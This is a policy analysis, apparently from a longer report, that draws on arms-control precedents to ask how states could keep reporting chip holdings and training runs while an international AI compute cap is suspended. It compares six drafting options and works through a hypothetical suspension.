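Russia continued to send launch notices after it stopped reporting under New START, and it continued the Vienna Document exchanges after it stopped reporting under the CFE Treaty. Each was covered by a separate agreement, which suggests that negotiators can protect a report by putting it in an agreement of its own.

Another obvious explanation for the launch notices is that they help prevent accidental nuclear war. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway and could not rule out an American missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the case he would have used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. A government about to test a missile has a strong interest in making sure the other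 side knows, however bad relations are. In April 2023, while the treaty was suspended, Russia and the United States each tested an intercontinental missile, and the two tests were about a week apart.

A launch notice also reveals very little. The other country's satellites will see the launch anyway, and a date with two areas on a map doesn't show how many warheads are deployed.

A Russian warning in November 2024 supports this second explanation. About half an hour before firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, Russia warned the United States through the channel the two countries use for launch notices. It did so even though the 1988 agreement covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, and the Kremlin said it had no duty to give notice.

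The American decision of 1 June 2023 fits both explanations. The United States stopped the notices that existed only under New START and kept those under the agreements of 1988 and 1989. But the State Department pointed out that most of the New START notices served to verify the treaty, so the United States would have stopped nearly the same ones if it had sorted them by purpose alone.

The Vienna Document is better evidence for keeping reporting separate from limits, because much of its data describes ordinary military units and has little to do with false alarms. Russia could suspend the CFE Treaty, with the flank limits it resented, and still exchange information under the Vienna Document, which set no limits on forces. It received NATO's data in return, which gave it a reason to stay. The document's lack of legal force evidently didn't matter much for those fifteen years. But the exchange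 stopped once Russia was fighting a full-scale war in Europe, when up-to-date lists of its army units would have been useful to Ukraine.

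## Keeping reports flowing after an AI limit is suspended

The United States and Russia kept exchanging launch notices after New START ended because both governments wanted them and the notices revealed little. A chip register or a notice of a training run reveals more, so a state that has suspended a cap on training needs a stronger reason to keep sending them. The case for continuing rests on three premises: rivals overestimate what they can't see, they respond with more restraint when they know the size of a breach, and an unbroken record of reports makes it easy to return to the limit. All three premises come from arms control, and applying them to AI is an inference.

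### What a rival assumes when reports stop

Suppose State A's last register listed 400,000 H100-equivalents, and A then suspends both the cap and its reports. Six months later, State B has to guess how many A has. If A has bought nothing, the figure is still 400,000. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a pause between two AI powers, assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, which would give A 800,000. B's planners will probably choose a number near the top of that range, because they would rather buy too many chips than fall behind. If A really has 450,000, B may expand its own capacity to match up to 350,000 chips that A doesn't have.

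History supports this premise only in part, because silence widens the range of guesses but doesn't reliably raise them. American officials misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that satellite photographs later showed did not exist. But in 1938 the naval powers were right about Japan's battleships, and may have guessed too low, since their new limit was far below the *Yamato*'s displacement.

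If state A stops reporting, state B will suspect that it is hiding something large, because a state with modest plans has a reason to prove they are modest. That suspicion is unfair if A's plans are modest, and avoiding it is then A's best reason to keep reporting. But a state that is building fast gains from keeping quiet, so the incentive to report is strongest for the states that B should worry about least.

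### Whether knowledge calms the response

If A announces a single run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, B can match that run and stop there. Britain behaved a little like this in 1938, when it offered to stay at 40,000 tons.

A report that confirms A's lead could make B speed up. In Gan's model, each government scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that advances secretly and meets no response scores 3.2, and one that keeps waiting while its rival advances scores 0.6. Gan chose the values behind these scores for illustration. Once B has proof that A is training, B races, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The prospect of this response deters A from cheating during a pause, but it can't do so during an open suspension, when A has already stopped complying.

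Still, B already knows from A's announcement that the cap is off. If A withholds its reports, B can race anyway, without knowing how fast A is going. Also, Gan's governments can only pause or advance, whereas a real government could train one matching model, buy more chips or wait a month. These replies are reasonable, but they don't cover the case in which A is further ahead than B had feared and an accurate report would speed B up.

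States also have less time for a measured response when an AI training cap is suspended than they did with naval limits, because warships still had to be built and the chips already exist. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that rely on verification alone and so leave states with large stocks of unrestricted chips, which it calls a "compute overhang". If such an agreement collapses, its members can immediately use those chips for the training it had prohibited, and the paper predicts an extremely rapid and dangerous race.

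The same paper argues that quick detection keeps each side's chance of winning such a race close to one half, because the other side can respond rapidly. It adds that fear of the race might even hold the agreement together. If that is right, reports are more valuable for AI than they were for battleships, but only if they arrive within days or weeks.

### What comes back with the chips

If A keeps filing reports during a suspension, returning inspectors can focus on the chips it has bought or scrapped and check a random sample of the rest. If A has filed nothing and kept no records, inspectors must recount everything, and some gaps in the record may be permanent, as with Iran's centrifuges.

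But A also brings back the models it trained in the meantime and the methods its engineers learned, which a chip register doesn't cover. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a related problem for Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China pause frontier AI together, and each can destroy the other's data centres if the deal fails. A defector might copy its model's parameters and algorithmic insights elsewhere just before losing its data centres, then start the race to rebuild with a decisive advantage.

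Unlike a state that dismantles a missile, a state that returns to a training cap keeps every model it trained while the cap was suspended. A return clause should therefore require the state to list those models and should specify whether it may train them further. Even then, the balance between the two countries would differ from what it was before the suspension.

### Targets, appearances and false figures

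A suspension usually means that relations are bad, and the site coordinates in a register could help an attacker. A's earlier registers have already given B most of these coordinates, so continued reporting adds only the new sites. A could report those as regional totals until the cap returns, though this would make the reports less accurate. A training run's address is more sensitive when combined with its dates, so A could report the run's size and dates without naming the building.

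Regular reports may also make a suspension look respectable. This matters if Finke is right that the great powers would observe the cap mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations, since he assumes that no government can switch off another's chips. Punctual reports could reduce that damage. The treaty can state that filing reports does not make a suspension lawful, and B can repeat this whenever it acknowledges a report. A precise figure also gives A's critics something definite to object to. But Iran still presented a series of well-documented breaches as moderate steps, so the concern about respectability has some force.

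False reports are harder to deal with. Germany gave Britain a precise but incorrect tonnage for the *Bismarck*, and A could misreport a training run in the same way once the inspectors had gone. B could still roughly check A's chip total from outside, but not how many operations a run had used.

Two duties in the MIRI draft would help if a treaty kept them in force during a suspension, and A could perform both without admitting inspectors. Parties promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other intelligence tools, or to deliberately conceal things from them. They must also protect whistleblowers. The draft forbids retaliation, voids non-disclosure agreements that would stop people from reporting violations, and obliges states to offer asylum. Even with these protections, an engineer in A would take a serious risk by helping B during a crisis.

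### What AI proposals say about exit

The MIRI draft lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the state must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must send all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. The technical body and the Council's members supervise this. After leaving, the state still faces sabotage or attack if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say the removal terms go beyond what they readily found in older treaties. They also concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

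An earlier version of the text, which accompanied a 2025 book, has the same notice period and also requires supervised removal of the chips, but a single international agency receives the notice, oversees the removal and approves where the chips go. The later version relies on the Council, which creates a problem if the United States or China leaves. The departing state would presumably keep its veto until the notice period ended, and could block every proposed destination for its own chips. It could then comply only by disabling them.

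Neither version of the withdrawal article provides for partial suspension. Under the later draft, a state that wanted a one-year exception to the training ban would need a rule change that neither the United States nor China vetoed. Otherwise, it would have to withdraw and give up its chips. If it withdrew, it would remain a party during the 12-month notice period, so it would still have to submit about four of its 90-day registers.

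Finke derives his four-month notice period from a different scenario, in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members need to be free to respond before the site opens, so he bases the notice period on construction times. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take longer, at 12 months. Finke notes that the calculation assumes members can't reliably prevent or predict such a build-up, and that construction could become faster. His proposal doesn't require a departing state to surrender its chips, so that state could begin a very large run the day after its notice expired.

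Finke also warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse will use the time beforehand to prepare for a larger effort. This suggests, though he doesn't say so, that the last reports before a planned expiry may be among the most useful.

Plan A assumes a longer and more elaborate deal. In Gan's summary, the two countries reach agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how they would first move almost all their chips into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", that the other side could audit. If the deal broke down, they would destroy the computing capacity added since it began. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country might hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China build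 its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, defends such precautions as a complement to letting computing capacity grow under a deal. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches, third-country sites and chips that stop working without a multinational licence, but include none of them in their draft. Forethought doubts that destruction would be quick enough, because even a few days' delay might let the defector finish. The critique *AI 2040* argues that Plan A covers chip visibility and mutual destruction in detail but contains no decision procedures.

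These proposals focus on what happens to a departing state's chips. None appears to specify what a state must report while a cap is suspended and the rest of the agreement continues. Negotiators who want such a reporting requirement will have to base it on older treaties.

### How often a state would have to report

The MIRI draft's registers, filed every 90 days, are too infrequent for this purpose. At 50 percent utilisation, about 260 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and 200,000 reach 5 × 10^26 in about 58 days. Suppose A files a register on 1 April and starts the 200,000-chip run the next day. The run finishes around 30 May, a month before the next register is due at the end of June. Both registers list the same chips at the same address. Even if the form had a column for runs in progress, A could truthfully leave it empty both times.

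A battleship under construction in 1938 would have appeared in several annual reports, but a register of chips does not show whether they were used that quarter to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

If each report lists the runs in progress, the shortest warning B can get is:

days left = length of run − reporting interval − days needed to compile the report

The table applies this to the 58-day run, allowing five days to compile each periodic report.

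| Form of report | Latest point at which B learns of the run | Days left before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Register every 90 days | After it has ended, or never | 0 |
| Register every 30 days | Day 35 | 23 |
| Register every 14 days | Day 19 | 39 |
| Notice 30 days before the start | 30 days before day 0 | 88 |

If a party sends a notice, it gives the others more warning than a periodic report would. But if the party sends nothing, the others can tell that something is overdue only if a periodic report was due. A suspension therefore calls for both, with periodic reports due much more often than was necessary under the cap.

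Those intervals would soon become too long as well. If A assigned 400,000 chips to the run, it would take 29 days and could fit between two monthly reports. At the growth rate Gan assumes, A would have twice as many chips in six months.

Gan reaches a similar conclusion about secret training during a pause. In the model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, because it must do more of its own research as less remains to copy. If the follower complies for a year before it starts training secretly, its chips have multiplied and it needs only 8.6 months. After two years of compliance, it needs 5.7 months. Taking ten months to discover a violation is therefore fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

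The required monitoring rises accordingly. Gan measures it as the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret advance:

required rate = temptation to cheat ÷ time available to respond

With Gan's illustrative value of 0.383 for the temptation, the required rate rises from 0.032 discoveries a month at the start to 0.067 after two years. Neither country would pay for more than 0.056 in the example, so the agreement becomes unsustainable in month 19. That limit excludes the cost of the secrets that monitoring reveals, and including it would probably make the agreement unsustainable sooner.

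A treaty could deal with this growth by tying the reporting interval to capacity. It might set the maximum interval at half the time a state's largest cluster would need to perform 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 29 days for a cluster of 200,000 H100s and about two weeks for one of 400,000. This rule is a suggestion that does not appear in any existing proposal, and it depends on the state declaring its largest cluster honestly.

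The threshold for notices may have to rise when the cap is suspended. A cluster of 200,000 H100s performs 10^25 operations in 28 hours, so a busy site could generate about 300 notices a year at that threshold. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same cluster nearly 12 days, so each notice is more likely to be significant. Smaller runs could go into the periodic report. Raising the threshold doesn't help with a cap of 10^24, because 260 chips could exceed that cap in a quarter, and no one would notice if a cluster that small failed to file a notice.

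### Six ways to draft the duty

The next table states each duty for the treaty between A and B, with invented deadlines.

| Option | What A must do while the cap is suspended |
|---|---|
| Separate reporting treaty | File chip registers and give 30 days' notice of large runs, whether or not any cap exists |
| Survival clause | Continue to perform the original treaty's reporting articles |
| Escalator clause | Before exceeding the cap, give 30 days' notice of the reason, the new ceiling and each planned run |
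| Reciprocal reporting | File monthly, but A may stop once B's report is 21 days late and must resume within 7 days of receiving it |
| Records held by a third party | Deposit full monthly records with an agreed custodian, who opens them when the cap returns |
| Devices that stay in place | Leave seals, cameras and network taps running, and not open, move or disconnect them |

A *separate reporting treaty* has the best legal footing. Its duties never depended on a cap, so nobody has to argue under Article 44 about whether they can survive without one. The launch notices under the 1988 agreement show this advantage. The AI incident channel in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, is also separate from any limit, although it covers accidents rather than ordinary training. In the early stage sketched in the MIRI draft, the two countries announce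 major runs before they accept limits, so negotiators could conclude the reporting treaty first.

However, a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that states will file. Finke points out that national climate plans under the Paris Agreement were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September. A could also leave a separate treaty under that treaty's exit clause. A's main incentive to stay would be receiving B's data.

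A *survival clause* takes one sentence, such as "suspension of Article 1 does not affect Articles 2 and 3". It settles the Article 44 question if the reporting articles make sense without the cap. But it adds no incentive to keep reporting, and a government prepared to suspend the whole treaty without a legal ground, as Russia did in 2023, would ignore the clause too.

The *escalator clause* gives A a lawful right to exceed the cap in return for its reports, which should appeal to a government that cares about its reputation. The 1936 naval treaty had this kind of clause. A could file an impeccable notice and then stop reporting, but the drafters could prevent this by making the right expire whenever a monthly report is late. Without inspections, B still learns the planned size, the dates and A's stated reason, which is enough to plan a response even if the size is only roughly right. A clause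 that is too easy to invoke would make the cap a formality, so it needs a narrow trigger, such as a larger run by a state outside the treaty.

*Reciprocal reporting* keeps B from sending data for years without getting any back, which is what happened to NATO countries after 2007. It works best when each government wants the other's figures, and poorly if one already has excellent spies. The grace period also has to be short. A 13-week grace period, which is how long the United States kept up its one-sided notifications in 2023, would let A finish a 58-day training run and get more than a month into the next while still receiving B's reports.

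*Records held by a third party* give B no information during the crisis, which is also why A might accept them. Like the sealed reports described earlier, they become useful when the parties want to restore the cap. The custodian's agreement should say that it continues through suspension and withdrawal. A could deposit false records, but hashes would prevent it from changing them later without detection.

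*Devices that stay in place* are the only option that produces evidence not written by A. They also fit Article 72 of the Vienna Convention well, because removing a network tap obstructs a treaty's resumption much more clearly than failing to send a form. If the taps keep transmitting during the suspension, B will notice when one stops.

A camera can show whether a missile has left its silo, but a data centre also needs taps or other devices that record the chips' work. Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment for Plan A to take one or two years to prepare. Forethought is more worried that a state would defeat the equipment, perhaps by using millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses. An attacker that had kept a device in its own building for a year without inspectors would have an even better chance. B should therefore treat recordings from a long suspension as useful but inconclusive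 evidence.

### One suspension under two drafts

Suppose State A has 400,000 H100-equivalents, State B has 300,000, and both have kept their training runs under a cap of 10^26 FLOP. In January, State C, which never joined the agreement, finishes a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. On 1 February, State A announces that it will suspend the cap for a year.

Under an escalator clause, A sends its notice that day, citing C's run. A sets a ceiling of 5 × 10^26 and announces one run on 200,000 chips at 50 percent utilisation, beginning on 3 March. B calculates that the run should end around 30 April. After two weeks of argument at home, B gives notice of a run of the same size on 150,000 chips, from 17 March until early June. B decides against an emergency purchase of chips because A has announced only one run.

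A reports on 1 May that the run ended on 29 April after 4.9 × 10^26 operations. But in mid-May, B's satellites show the site's cooling plant still working at full capacity. B asks why. A replies within five days, as the MIRI draft requires, that the chips have gone back to serving customers. B can't check this. If A is lying, the site could perform another 2.7 × 10^26 operations in May alone.

C joins the treaty that autumn, and A returns to the cap the following February with 450,000 chips and a complete set of registers. Inspectors need a few weeks to check the changes. The hardest negotiations are about the two new models, which both countries want to keep.

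Suppose the treaty allows A to suspend the cap immediately and has a reciprocal reporting article instead of an escalator. A starts the same run on 2 February. If A filed its report on 1 March, as required, B would learn of the run with 31 days left. But the two governments are quarrelling over chip exports, and A sends nothing. B sends its own March report anyway and protests. When the grace period ends on 22 March, A has completed 48 of the run's 58 days. B withholds its April report, and A finishes the run on 1 April without B knowing it took place.

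Both sides then stay silent until July, when A sends four overdue reports and B resumes reporting within the week. The record has no missing reports when A returns to the cap, but A wrote much of it months late, and the February run first appears in a document from July. B's inspectors will want to see purchase records, electricity bills and some of the saved training files before they trust the record.

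The reciprocal article worked as its drafters intended, since B sent only one report without getting one in return. But it also meant that after one missed report, neither side reported for three months. If A had ignored the escalator clause, B would have been just as badly informed, but A would have been in breach of the cap from the first day it exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Drafters could combine the two provisions by letting a party exceed the cap only if it gives notice of its training runs, and letting the other party retaliate only by withholding its chip registers, which are still useful when they arrive late.
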